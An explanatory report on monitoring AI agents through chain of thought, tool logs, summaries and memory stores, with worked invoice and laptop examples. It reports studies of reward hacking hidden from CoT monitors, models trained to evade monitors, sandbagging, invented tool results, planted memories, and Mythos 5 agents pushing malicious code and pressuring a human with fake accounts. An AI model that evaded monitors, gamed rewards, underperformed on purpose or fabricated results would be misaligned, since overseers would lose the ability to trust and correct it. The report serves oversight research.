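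When a file's lock state had not flipped since it last appeared in the prompt, Qwen3-8B scored 0.99 without reasoning. After an odd number of flips, it scored 0.28, worse than guessing, because it tended to repeat the outdated state from the prompt. With its own reasoning, it scored 0.77 after an odd number of flips. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.56 after flips, with or without reasoning.

Qwen3-8B tried to move locked files even though it answers questions about such files almost perfectly. In the main runs without reasoning, it broke the rule 112 times on log files, and in 106 of those cases the last lock value in the prompt was "locked" and nothing had changed it since. So a monitor can't assume that an agent will leave a file alone just because the agent correctly answers that the file is locked.

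The study is a preprint about one toy task, and both models are small and come from the same developer. The full history stayed in the prompt, whereas compaction removes much of it in real agents. Earlier reasoning probably matters more when it is the only surviving record. The swaps show how a model uses text that someone else put in its CoT, which may differ from how it uses text it has just written. The researchers tested no monitors, so the claim that a monitor can use the text is only an inference from the finding that the action depends on it.

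### Retention in other models and tasks

The finding that retained reasoning adds little does not hold for every model. Li, Jia and colleagues tested eight open models on tool-calling tasks with several user turns in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (2026). They deleted the reasoning from all earlier turns, kept the actions and results, and let the model reason as usual in the current turn. Qwen3-8B solved 34.4% of tasks with its earlier reasoning and 34.9% without it, which agrees with the file-lock result. But Baichuan-M2-32B fell from 51.8% to 0.5%, and GLM-Z1-9B from 19.2% to 2.7%. The other five models changed by less than four percentage points.

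Size doesn't explain this, because two other models with 32 billion parameters barely changed. In one task, Baichuan-M2-32B needed four calls with its earlier reasoning, but stopped after one call without it. In another task, Qwen3-8B made up for the deleted reasoning by working everything out again, but this took 410 calls instead of 6.

Deleting old reasoning may also stop a model from writing new reasoning. Mouseli and Moayedi observed this in Qwen3-8B when they used a plain-text prompt instead of its usual chat format. When the model's history showed only commands, 87% of its turns contained almost no reasoning, compared with 13% when the history included earlier reasoning. Violations rose from 7.6% to 17.7%. Something similar might explain Baichuan's collapse. If so, part of the apparent value of old reasoning is that it prompts the model to keep reasoning in writing.

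Other results on retention point in both directions:

- *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that keeping earlier reasoning improved Qwen3 models by about 2–5% on the same family of tool-calling tasks that Li and colleagues used. The two papers therefore disagree about Qwen3-8B, though only by a few points.
- In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), deleting all past reasoning did not lower the average score on 80 office, coding, security and web tasks. Small deletions could still send the agent down a different path, because one changed tool call leads to different results and then to different reasoning.
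- *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-Flash in conversations with a goal, such as persuading someone to donate. Keeping earlier reasoning lowered the average result on three of four tasks and slightly raised it on the fourth.

Current reasoning can also protect an agent from its own past mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) filled models' histories with varying shares of wrong answers and measured their accuracy at turn 100. Models that answered directly got worse as the share of errors grew, but Qwen3 models that reasoned first stayed stable, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This fits the stale-note result, where reasoning at the moment of decision also made the agent less dependent on what it had written before.

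### Does current reasoning steer other agents?

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, ran a similar swap on gpt-oss-20b, a model from a different developer, OpenAI. Their agent moves through a grid with walls to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They combined the prompt from one decision with the start of the reasoning from another, then made the model choose a direction immediately. On average, the model gave a probability of 0.60–0.67 to the direction that matched the transplanted reasoning and 0.13–0.17 to the one that matched the actual prompt.

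They also found that the model's preferred direction usually stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the CoT stated an explicit decision, the preference had nearly always settled beforehand, typically about 500 tokens earlier. Much of the later text may therefore elaborate on a choice the model has already made, although the earlier text helped produce that choice.

*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) reports a contrary result for a model that writes out its reasoning before it moves a robot arm. Removing the reasoning changed the gripper command in 18.6% of action segments, and replacing it with gibberish changed the command in 22.2%, so the text had some effect. But reversing the stated action changed the command in only 18.8%, and the arm didn't move in the direction the edit was meant to produce. A monitor could therefore predict little about this robot's next movement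 from its CoT.

*Why2Speak* (2026) shows how an experiment can mistake dependence on the format of reasoning for dependence on its content. It studies models that decide whether to intervene or stay silent. Deleting the reasoning made the base model intervene almost every time, but part of this effect came from breaking the format the model expects. A comparison with neutral filler showed that the content of the reasoning had only a modest influence. This objection applies less to the file-lock study, because neither dots nor fluent reasoning from another episode reproduced the benefit in that study.

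The most serious complication is that, in two small models, a simple classifier could predict whether the model would call a tool from activations recorded before it wrote any reasoning (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026, *Therefore I am. I Think*). Pushing the activations towards or away from a tool call changed the decision in 11% to 79% of cases at the strongest setting, depending on the model, the test and the direction.

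The CoT often supported the changed action. When Qwen3-4B was asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, it normally explained that it couldn't play music. After the push, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100. Such a CoT still predicts the action but doesn't reveal what caused it. This is compatible with the swap results, because the text can steer the action while something in the activations steers the text.

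### Notes and reasoning as evidence

For a monitor, a stored note is mainly evidence of what the agent concluded when it wrote it. The current reasoning is better evidence of what the agent will do next, at least for models that behave like the two Qwen models. Suppose the invoice agent's firm receives a message on Wednesday that supplier B's bank account is under investigation, but the note "supplier B approved" is still in the memory store on Thursday. A monitor should look for events after the note was written and check whether Thursday's reasoning takes them into account.

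Earlier notes are a greater concern for monitoring when the agent reading them writes no reasoning. In the file-lock task, notes had the most influence on agents that didn't reason, and those agents were also the least likely to notice that a note was out of date.

Keeping earlier reasoning in the prompt can also leave a monitor with less new reasoning to read at each step. Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,300 characters of reasoning per turn when the harness removed its earlier reasoning and about 3,600 when the harness kept it.

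A monitor's accuracy also depends on which part of the CoT it reads. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, compared the unaltered reasoning of poker-playing agents with their moves. When the agents wrote their decision on a labelled line, the move contradicted it in 0.7% to 1.8% of cases across three models. When a program inferred the decision from phrases in the free text of two of the models, it reported contradictions in 22% and 26% of cases, mostly because the agents mention several options before choosing one. A monitor that relies on such phrases could therefore produce many false alarms.

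The larger gap was between the agents' reasoning and their conclusions. In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated a 42% chance of winning and correctly restated a rule under which it should raise, but then decided to call because the hand seemed marginal. It did call, as it had decided, though a monitor that read only the estimate and the rule would have predicted a raise.

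## Reasoning that happens in tool calls and tool results

The agents in the file-lock and poker tasks had to work out each decision themselves. Agents in ordinary use can run a script, look something up or ask another agent, so their CoT may contain only a plan and a result.

Suppose the firm from the invoice example asks its agent to order forty laptops from the cheapest supplier that can deliver within a month. A file contains four quotations:

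| Supplier | Price | Delivery time |
|---|---|---|
| A | €48,000 | 10 days |
| B | €41,000 | (blank) |
| C | €44,000 | 21 days |
| D | €46,000 | 12 days |

### Code that makes the choice

The agent reasons, "I'll remove the unsuitable quotations and take the cheapest of the rest." It then writes a script that keeps the quotations with a delivery time of at most 14 days, sorts them by price and prints the first one. The script prints "D, 46000". The agent concludes that D is the cheapest suitable supplier and places the order.

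The script's selection rule determined the answer. Its 14-day limit is stricter than the month the firm allowed, and it removed C, which costs €2,000 less than D. The script also removed B, because B's delivery time was blank and a blank value fails the comparison. B is €5,000 cheaper than D and might deliver in time, but the agent never asked about its delivery time. None of this appears in the CoT, although the CoT accurately describes what the agent did.

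*Astra is hard to monitor* reports that in OpenAI's tests of Astra, CoT-only and action-only monitors also see the inputs. Such a CoT-only monitor would see that the firm allowed a month, but it would have no limit to compare with the request, because the reasoning contains only the word "suitable". An action-only monitor sees the request, the script and the result. It can catch the 14-day limit, but it can't determine whether the agent misread the request or had a reason for the limit. A full-context monitor can look for a reason in the CoT, but here it would find none.

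No monitor detects B, because the script read the file without printing its contents. To detect it, a monitor needs access to the file and preferably a code tool of its own. If the monitor reruns the script with a 30-day limit, it gets C instead of D, which shows that the limit affected the answer.

Some evidence suggests that models' answers follow a tool call more closely than they follow text. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) tested eight models on four datasets to see whether their final answers depended on an intermediate structure that should determine them. When the models passed the structure to a tool, the gap between the structure and the answer nearly disappeared on all four datasets. This may be partly because the tool does calculations that the model would otherwise get wrong. The code and its inputs therefore probably give a monitor better evidence of what produced the answer than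 the agent's description of them does.

### Premises that come from retrieved text

Before ordering, the agent looks up D's warranty. The search returns a long page with one sentence promising on-site repair within two days. The agent reasons, "D offers on-site repair, so the order meets the firm's support policy." But the terms on the page are for customers in another country.

A CoT-only monitor sees a plausible claim with no source. The claim could come from a web page or the model's training, or it could be made up. An action-only monitor has the page and the order but has to infer which of several hundred sentences mattered. A full-context monitor can search the page for the sentence behind the claim, and it may notice the country. If the page itself is wrong, the monitor needs a second source, as the agent did.

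Agents sometimes give up a correct belief because of a bad tool result. *ToolGate* (2026) examined agents that use tools to answer questions about images. The researchers made the agents answer before and after each tool call and had another model judge whether the tool's output was right. In 309 cases the output was wrong and the agent's earlier answer was correct, and in 43 of these (13.9%) the agent switched to a wrong answer. The figure is rough because two runs of the judging model disagreed on 35% of the cases.

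*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) describes a broader experiment of this kind. The researchers corrupt what an agent receives from a web search, a second language model or a code interpreter, and vary how plausible the false content is and how the tool presents it. They also test whether warnings in the prompt or information about the tool make agents more careful. The second language model's reports are hard for a monitor to assess because a guess may read like a finding.

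### Reasoning in code comments, drafts and messages

An agent can also reason in text it writes as part of an action, and that text then serves the same purpose as a CoT. Suppose the laptop agent's CoT is only "Now run the comparison", but its script contains the comment "B left delivery blank and chasing them would hold up the order, so drop them." The agent might also write to a second agent, "Only check D's warranty, the others won't make it in time."

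The useful evidence here is in the comment and the message, which an action-only monitor can read and a CoT-only monitor cannot. A full-context monitor gains little over the action-only one. Monitors can read drafts that the agent overwrites only if the harness logged them.

### When the reasoning and the tool record disagree

Agents also ignore correct tool results. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) analysed the wrong answers of four models on four difficult datasets. In at least 15% of the errors for every model on every dataset, the tool was right but the model kept to its own conflicting reasoning. This figure covers only wrong answers, so it doesn't show how often agents ignore correct results overall. But together with the *ToolGate* result, it means a monitor can't assume that the answer follows the tool result, or that it follows the agent's own earlier view.

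Some agents make up tool results. In one case in *AgentAbstain* (2026), the instructions required the agent to call a verification tool before continuing, but the tool wasn't available. Gemini 3 Flash made up the verification without calling any tool. Claude Opus 4.7 listed the missing tool and gave the user three options, GPT-5.5 reported that the tool was unavailable, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to proceed. In another case, a model told the user that it had no word-counting tool but carried out the later steps anyway.

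*AgentRobustBench* (2026) lists bug reports of the same problem in working software. In one, the model runs past the marker where it should stop and wait for the tool, and writes the tool's response itself. In another, it claims to have data it never requested.

An invented result is hard to spot in the CoT, because "the check passed" looks the same whether or not a check took place. It should be easy to spot in the log, where no call matches the claim. But a simple automatic check may help less than it seems to. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a monitor that makes no calls to a language model. It reduced the share of wrong answers mainly by making the agent abstain more often, and it did no better than abstaining at random.

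A missing call is also poor evidence that the model knew the answer. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) found that models either failed to call a tool they needed or called one they didn't need in 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic cases and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual ones. Probes of the models' activations suggest that most of these mismatches arise when the model turns its internal estimate of whether it needs the tool into an action.

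The stated reason for a tool call can be wrong too. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites earlier evidence that an agent's plans and its reasons for using a tool may be justifications that don't determine what it does. It warns that agents can then store such reasoning in memory. Sometimes the reasoning conflicts with the call. *Mind the GAP* (2026) defines a signal for cases where the reasoning mentions a risk but the model makes the forbidden tool call anyway. The signal relies on a list of word patterns, so it misses risks described in unexpected terms. It also requires both the CoT and the tool call, which only a full-context monitor has.

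Mismatches can have a predictable direction. Wang found that when Claude Haiku 4.5 misapplied its own stated rule in the poker experiment, it erred on the cautious side 99.5% of the time. A monitor can adjust its predictions for this pattern, though the pattern may not hold in purchasing tasks.

### Pachocki's supervision problem

A monitor can read a code comment or a message to a customer, but developers also grade such text in training. Pachocki (2026) explains in *An Alien Mind* that this grading threatens CoT monitoring. OpenAI tries not to grade the CoT so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything there.

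OpenAI also hid the CoT from users when it released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, mainly to protect the CoT from supervision pressure in the long term. If customers could read the CoT, OpenAI would presumably have to make it polite and harmless, like any other product text. A secondary reason was to stop competitors from training models on the CoT.

This works as long as the reasoning and the output are separate. Pachocki writes that models increasingly mix their reasoning with tool use and with communication with people and other AIs, and that developers have to supervise many of these interactions. For example, developers have to grade an agent's emails to customers, so if the agent works out its plan in an email, they grade the plan too.

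The laptop agent shows how this might happen. Suppose a grader marks down the script because the agent admits in a comment that it couldn't be bothered to ask B for a delivery time. An agent that drops B without a comment gets a better grade for the same behaviour. After enough training, the agent still drops B but no longer writes the comment, even though nobody wanted to penalise candour.

Korbak and colleagues describe the same weakness in older models that reason only when prompted. These models' reasoning is part of their output, so training pushes it to look helpful and harmless. Reasoning that moves from the CoT into messages is under the same pressure.

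It is unclear how much of the recent decline this explains. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that OpenAI has added misalignment monitoring to all tool-using inference in its external deployment of Astra. In his essay, Pachocki also names the two causes that OpenAI's November study measured, CoT controllability and no-CoT capability. According to the newsletter The Deep View, he attributed the loss at a press briefing largely to increasing intelligence in general, which suggests that mixed reasoning is only part of the problem.

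Developers can also train against the chain of thought by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during training of Claude Mythos. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed far fewer chains of thought from Opus 4.6.

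### What happens when only the output is graded

Even if the reward function never reads the CoT, training still changes it, because the same model writes both the CoT and the output. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, use a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts each query eight times. Each attempt gets an advantage:

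Advantage = reward of the attempt − average reward of all eight attempts

If two attempts earn a reward of 1 and six earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the two successful attempts get an advantage of +0.75 and the others get −0.25. Training then makes every token in an attempt, including the CoT tokens, more or less likely according to that attempt's advantage. It therefore reinforces whatever reasoning came before a rewarded output, even if that reasoning contributed little to the reward.

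Yan and Hewitt studied what happens when the reward is wrong, as it sometimes will be in complex tasks that nobody can check perfectly. They trained three open models (gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano) on three tasks whose rewards contradicted the task's purpose. They also trained a control version of each model on a correct reward. The monitor received the query, the task's purpose and the CoT, and judged whether the model was pursuing a different goal.

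| Task | What the wrong reward favoured | Hack rate with the wrong reward | Monitorability (g-mean²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an answer within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% | 0.08–0.31 |
| Score two equally good responses | Preferring Gemini's response to Claude's | 93–100% | 0.01–0.04 |
| Solve a coding problem | Passing some tests but not all | 59–67% | 0.00–0.27 |

The ranges cover the three models. Control models hacked in 5% of cases on average. The monitor caught only 18% of the hacks by the models with the wrong reward.

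This version of g-mean² adjusts for hacks that would have happened anyway. In the coding task, gpt-oss-20b met the definition of a hack 67% of the time with the wrong reward and 15% of the time with the right one. The wrong reward therefore accounts for (67 − 15) / 67 = 78% of its hacks, and a monitor that flags 78% of them gets the maximum detection score.

The models trained on the wrong reward still reasoned about the task as the prompt described it. In the length task, a model could write three times the permitted number of words after reasoning mainly about how to stay within the limit. In some coding runs, the CoT shrank to phrases such as "Output code", so the monitor had nothing to check. When the CoT contained a draft of the solution, the monitor sometimes detected that the draft was wrong. Replacing a weak monitor with a much stronger one raised the score by only 0.09 on average.

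This can happen even when the prompt doesn't contradict the reward. When the researchers removed the word limit from the prompt, average monitorability in the length task barely changed, from 0.21 to 0.19. It fell for two of the three models and rose for the third, gpt-oss-120b, which tended to list many topics to cover and so revealed that its answer would be long.

Yan and Hewitt also gave the CoTs to the original models, which had never trained on the task. In the length task, these CoTs led to over-long answers nearly as often as CoTs that openly stated the aim of exceeding the limit, apparently because they listed so many topics. They influenced the output without revealing what the training had rewarded. The tasks involve single answers without tools, and the reward errors are cruder than most real ones, so the results show that this failure can happen but not how common it is in agents.

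### Which rewards do harm

Nine months before Astra, OpenAI reported in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) that in its own training, reinforcement learning at what was then frontier scale didn't appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. It also found that models that reason for longer tend to be easier to monitor.

Training can even improve monitorability. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether the answer is correct. Monitorability often rose even though it wasn't a training goal, most consistently when the training included instruction-following tasks and varied data. But monitorability sometimes fell as capability rose, and training with longer contexts may have hindered it. The effect of longer contexts is worth studying further because agents need them.

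These findings are compatible with Yan and Hewitt's experiment. If the reward matches the task, reasoning about the task is also reasoning about how to earn the reward, and a monitor can read it. But if the reward favours something else, the model can learn the rewarded behaviour while its CoT is still about the task.

Rewards applied directly to the CoT can do more damage, depending on what they encourage. A reward for reasoning in French would not reduce the information available to a monitor that reads French, since the model can still describe its hacks. But if a model is penalized for mentioning hacks while hacking still earns a reward, it scores best by hacking without mentioning it, as Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to pass the visible tests of coding problems while evading a CoT monitor. As the starting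 point for *Monitorability Is Trainable*, they picked a version that hacked often and hid it. It cheated on 86.3% of problems, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating.

Penalties for length fall in between. Developers use them to save money and don't ask the model to hide anything. Anwar and colleagues rewarded gpt-oss-120b for short reasoning when its answer was correct, and a second model rated each CoT from 0 to 4 for coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed for the answer) and legibility. The monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two ratings. After 200 training steps, the average score had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 on difficult science questions and from 3.87 to 3.63 on competition maths.

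These losses are modest. But if a length penalty counts only CoT tokens, an agent might respond by doing more of its thinking in scripts and messages, and the score wouldn't measure that shift.

### What outsiders can read

*Beyond Training* found that OpenAI's customers see only summaries of the reasoning and that some Anthropic models show none of it by default. Other models give access to the full CoT. OpenAI used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek R1 model in its 2025 comparison for that reason, and anyone who runs an open-weight model such as gpt-oss can read everything it writes.

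An outsider without the raw CoT can ask the model to reason in its visible answer and monitor that instead. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tested how good a substitute this is. It compared private and visible reasoning in six open and proprietary models and found five recurring differences:

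- planning how to word the response
- talking to oneself
- checking results
- trying an approach and backing out of it
- signposting the structure of the argument

For some models, one or two of these features could distinguish private from visible reasoning more than 90% of the time. The differences were larger on harder datasets and when the reasoning changed the final answer, which is when an accurate record matters most for monitoring. They also varied by model family, and classifiers trained on other models worked poorly on Claude.

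*Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) found something similar by sorting reasoning steps into types of thinking. Steps that evaluate something made up 18.8% of private reasoning but only 5.4% of the reasoning in the output. Nearly three quarters of the steps in the output recalled facts or applied procedures. Most readers probably want answers like this, but such answers leave out many of the doubts and checks that would be useful for monitoring.

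The gap is most worrying when a model has something to hide. In the ICML study's sandbagging tests, models knew they were being monitored and tried to underperform without being detected. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 8% of the time when it reasoned in private and 47% when it reasoned in the visible output, mainly because it left its intention out of the visible text. Reasoning in the visible output also made it much harder to detect that a model had followed a hint.

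This is a reason not to treat an agent's reasoning in a code comment or message as equivalent to a private CoT. An action-only monitor can read all of that reasoning, but the model may be able to leave its intentions out of a message as easily as out of an answer.

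## Reasoning carried over in summaries and memory stores

Scripts and messages usually belong to the same session as the action they lead to, so a monitor with a wide enough scope can find them. Summaries and stored notes are harder to trace because they can come from an earlier session or from a different model.

The invoice agent's note "supplier B approved" has no author or date. It also leaves out the evidence for the approval and the underlying assumption that the supplier had simply changed banks. Longer notes and better memory systems keep more information, but every step between writing an item and using it can remove some.

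### What goes into the store

In the simplest design, the agent writes a note itself with a tool call. A monitor watching that session can compare the note with the reasoning just before it and see what the agent left out.

Other designs give this job to a second model. Qian, Cao and Liu (2026), in *MemoBrain*, describe a memory model that works alongside an agent with search and code tools. The agent works in episodes, each consisting of some reasoning, the tool calls that follow and their results. After each episode the memory model writes a short entry, called a thought:

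Episode = (execution details, outcome)

New thought = φ(episode, memory so far)

Here φ is the memory model. A thought records which sub-problem the agent worked on, what information or tools it used, and the outcome, meaning whatever moved the task forward. It leaves out the execution details, which are the tool calls and their raw output. For the invoice agent, a thought would include the outcome "supplier B is a registered company" but omit the text of the register page and the bank's reply.

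Each thought also links to the earlier thoughts it builds on. A monitor that can read these links can see which earlier conclusions a new one depends on, but it still can't check the web pages those conclusions are based on.

The agent then uses these thoughts as the record of its own progress, even though another model wrote them. Its CoT can't show how the memory model selected what to keep. Monitoring that selection also requires the memory model's inputs and outputs.

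### What compaction and pruning drop

When Codex runs out of room, it replaces almost the whole history with one summary. MemoBrain is more selective. As the context approaches its limit, the memory model picks entries to shorten and has two ways of doing so:

- **Folding** replaces a series of thoughts about one sub-problem with a single summary, once the last of them has settled the matter. A settled matter can also be a negative one, such as repeated searches that found nothing.
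- **Flushing** shortens an individual thought that led nowhere, that a later attempt superseded or that no longer matters. The short version still records that the attempt took place and how it ended, so that the agent doesn't try it again.

The invoice agent's Monday might produce these four thoughts:

| Thought | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | Searched the public register; supplier B exists |
| 2 | Compared bank accounts; no match |
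| 3 | Looked for the new account on the supplier's website; page didn't load |
| 4 | Supplier has probably changed banks; approved |

The memory model could shorten the third thought to "website check failed" and later combine all four into "supplier B checked and approved". The agent would then continue without the mismatch, the failed check or the word "probably" in its context. A more careful memory model might write "approved, bank account unconfirmed". The summary depends on whether the memory model treats thought 4 as conclusive, which the agent does not control.

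MemoBrain can mark earlier thoughts as inactive but keep them in its memory graph, so a monitor with access to the graph may see more than the agent does. A full-context monitor that reads only the agent's prompt can't see thoughts that the prompt no longer contains.

Qian and colleagues' training method also affects what the memory model keeps. The model first learned to imitate thoughts written by DeepSeek V3.2, a larger model. The researchers then sampled several sets of folding and flushing decisions for the same memory, compared how the agent reasoned afterwards, and trained the model to prefer the better set. This rewards memories that help the agent finish its task, so the model gets no reward for keeping a doubt that would matter to an auditor but doesn't change the agent's answer.

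Developers have good reason to adopt such systems. Qian and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter version on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants that use tools, and WebWalkerQA, which requires navigating websites. With the GLM-4.6 agent, the memory model raised the average score from 63.1% to 71.8% on GAIA and from 58.2% to 66.5% on WebWalkerQA. With a specialised research agent, the gains were smaller, from 68.9% to 74.5% on GAIA and from 68.2% to 69.6% on WebWalkerQA.

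Long-running agents go through compaction many times, and each round can lose more information. If each compaction has a 90% chance of keeping a caveat (an invented figure), and a lost caveat never returns, the caveat has about a 35% chance of surviving ten compactions and a 12% chance of surviving twenty. The conclusion it qualifies will probably last longer because the agent keeps using it.

### An answer chosen by its identifier

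An agent's final reasoning can also be short because the memory contains the finished answer. This happens by design in a Meta system that Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues describe in *Thinking Before Thinking* (September 2026). They call its method agentic meta-reasoning. One model, the controller, decides what to do next, and other models or coding agents, the workers, do it.

The system saves every output as an artifact with a permanent identifier. An artifact can be an attempted solution, a critique or a note by the controller. Between rounds of work, the controller keeps only a short description of the run so far, which it rewrites each time. It can look up artifacts when it needs them. Each round has four stages:

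1. **Assess.** The controller reads the new artifacts and updates its description of the run.
2. **Propose.** It lists possible next steps without being told how much of the budget remains.
3. **Evaluate.** It weighs these steps against the remaining budget and picks one.
4. **Dispatch.** It writes the instructions for the workers and chooses which artifacts each of them receives, or it ends the run.

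To end the run, the controller names an artifact already in memory, and the system submits it as the final answer. The controller can't write a new answer at this point, so it has to have a worker produce one first.

Suppose the task is a mathematical proof. One worker writes a proof, which the system saves as artifact 2. A second worker receives artifact 2 and finds a gap in one lemma (artifact 3). A third receives both artifacts and repairs the gap (artifact 4), and a check of the repair finds no problems (artifact 5). The controller's last reasoning step might then be "Artifact 4 passed its check, submit it."

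A monitor that reads only the controller's reasoning learns why the controller chose artifact 4 but sees none of the mathematics. It needs that artifact to judge the proof and the earlier artifacts to see how the proof developed. Even the artifacts may not contain the workers' CoTs, because they are the workers' outputs. The controller's description is an even weaker source, because it can lose qualifications between rounds. If "lemma probably fine" becomes "lemma fine" in the next version, the monitor can't recover the "probably" unless the harness logged the old version.

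Dahal and colleagues allowed up to 1,200 model calls on ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents reconstruct programs. With GPT-5.5, their system passed 71.5% of the tests, compared with 58.0% for Codex and 63.7% for a simpler agent that had the same workers but whose controller made each decision in one step from the full history. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the short description, the four stages or the use of memory. On small budgets, the extra deliberation could make results worse.

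### How retrieval picks items

Once a store is too large to fit into the context window, something has to select what the agent sees. Most systems use a vector index. An embedding model converts each note and the current query into lists of numbers, and the index ranks the notes by how closely their lists point in the same direction:

Similarity = (query · note) / (|query| × |note|)

The harness pastes the k highest-ranked notes into the prompt, where k is a fixed number. Imagine that the invoice agent had saved its doubt after all, but as a separate note. These are invented scores for the query "Can I pay supplier B?":

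| Note | Age | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier B approved | 3 days | 0.88 |
| Supplier B sends its invoices as PDFs | 8 months | 0.74 |
| Account didn't match the register, phone them before paying | 3 days | 0.52 |

With k = 2, the agent retrieves the approval and a useless remark about PDFs. The warning ranks third, partly because it doesn't name the supplier. The ranking also ignores age, so a note from last year can displace a correction from yesterday. A monitor of the session sees two notes that look relevant enough, and nothing in the prompt indicates that a third exists.

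Jiang, Li and Li (2026), in *MemRetriever*, identify the same weaknesses. One query often misses evidence scattered over several conversations, and a fixed k lets in noise for simple questions and cuts off evidence for complex ones. They instead use a separate search model that reasons about what is missing before each step. It can send several queries at once, send one precise query to fill a gap, or remove irrelevant notes from those found so far. When it judges the evidence sufficient, it passes the remaining notes to the model that answers the question.

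Such a search could find the warning. After reading "supplier B approved", the search model might look for the basis of the approval and send a second query about the bank account. But the search model's reasoning now determines which facts the answering model sees. If the search model discards the warning as irrelevant, the explanation is in that model's reasoning, and a monitor that reads only the answering model's CoT cannot find it.

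Jiang and colleagues try to prevent harmful deletions. In training, the search model gets a reward for finding more of the evidence that a reference list marks as necessary, a small reward for removing redundant notes, and a large penalty for removing useful evidence. A second model tests whether the final selection is enough to answer the question. This should protect the evidence on the reference list, but a caveat that isn't needed for the expected answer could still count as noise.

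### From stored item to premise

A selected note enters the new context as a tool result or as part of the prompt. If the agent then writes in its CoT "My notes list supplier B as approved, but I can't see why", a monitor can see that the claim came from the notes and that the reason for the approval is missing. The agent might instead write "Supplier B is approved, so I'll pay", which states the approval as fact without giving its source. Or it might pay without mentioning the approval.

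The third case can occur even when the agent reasons at length. Similarly, the models that Bürger and colleagues tested rarely mentioned that a patient's sex had affected the diagnosis.

Rechecking a note would often take the agent most of the work that the memory was supposed to save, so agents probably rely on most notes without rechecking them. This makes it hard for a monitor to treat an unsupported premise as a warning sign, because it would have to flag nearly every session that uses memory.

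### Mistaken and planted memories

A mistaken memory can seem better supported over time. On Thursday the agent pays supplier B because of Monday's note, then saves "paid supplier B, no problems". A month later, a new session retrieves both notes and reasons that the firm has approved the supplier and already paid it once. The second note is not independent evidence, since the agent paid only because of the first. If the account belongs to a fraudster, "no problems" means only that nobody has complained yet.

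When several agents share a memory store, the error can also reach agents that took no part in the original check. They are even less likely to notice it, because the session where the doubt came up isn't part of their history.

A planted memory has the same effect, but someone put it there deliberately. For example, a supplier's web page might falsely state that the firm has already vetted the supplier. If the agent saves this claim in its notes, it appears in later sessions among the agent's own conclusions. A monitor could see that the claim came from the supplier during the session in which the agent read the page. In later sessions the source is no longer visible, and the agent's CoT can be honest while repeating the claim.

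A monitor therefore can't tell a planted note from an honest mistake by reading the later CoT. The difference may not matter much when deciding whether to stop a payment, since the approval has no support either way. It matters afterwards, because the firm has to know whether to correct one note or search the memory store for everything else from the same source.

Agents don't always follow what their memory contains, though. UK AISI tested this with Anthropic's Mythos 5 after an incident in August 2026, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. In that incident, which happened during an earlier UK AISI test, agents running on the model tried to get malicious code into a software project without authorisation and created fake accounts to pressure a human into approving it. No real-world harm resulted.

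To find out why, the researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard compaction summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, but the attack rate didn't fall. The model often justified the attack by wrongly concluding that its targets were simulated. When asked, it could agree that the attack would be harmful and then carry it out anyway.

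This test shows that correcting an agent's memory may not correct its behaviour. The summary contained true information, so the test doesn't show how readily agents believe false notes. The wrong justifications all erred in the same direction, since Mythos 5 never mistook a simulated target for a real one. It would be worth testing whether agents that dismiss notes that stand in their way more easily accept notes that help them, because a planted note could exploit this.

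The summary was useful for monitoring even though the model disregarded it. A monitor that read only the chain of thought would see the claim that the target was simulated, which is plausible during a test. A monitor that also read the summary could see that the reasoning contradicted what the agent had been told. In its own analysis, Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately.

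### Text memory as a lasting record

The contradiction was visible because the summary was text. Text memory is in some ways easier to monitor than a CoT. Notes outlast the session, so an investigator can search them months later, compare versions and look for other entries about the same supplier. A customer whose model provider hides the CoT can still read the agent's notes if they are in files on the customer's own systems.

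The agent also needs notes that it can understand in a later session without the original context, which limits how cryptic they can be. A note like "Supplier B approved" explains little, but any reader can understand what it means.

Dahal and colleagues used such a record. Their system logs which artifacts the controller supplied for each piece of work, and these links form a graph of how later results build on earlier ones. In the proof example, artifact 4 has links from artifacts 2 and 3. If someone can grade the artifacts separately, the graph and the saved artifacts can show whether no worker ever found a correct proof or the controller had one in memory and submitted a flawed revision. The final score alone can't distinguish these two cases.

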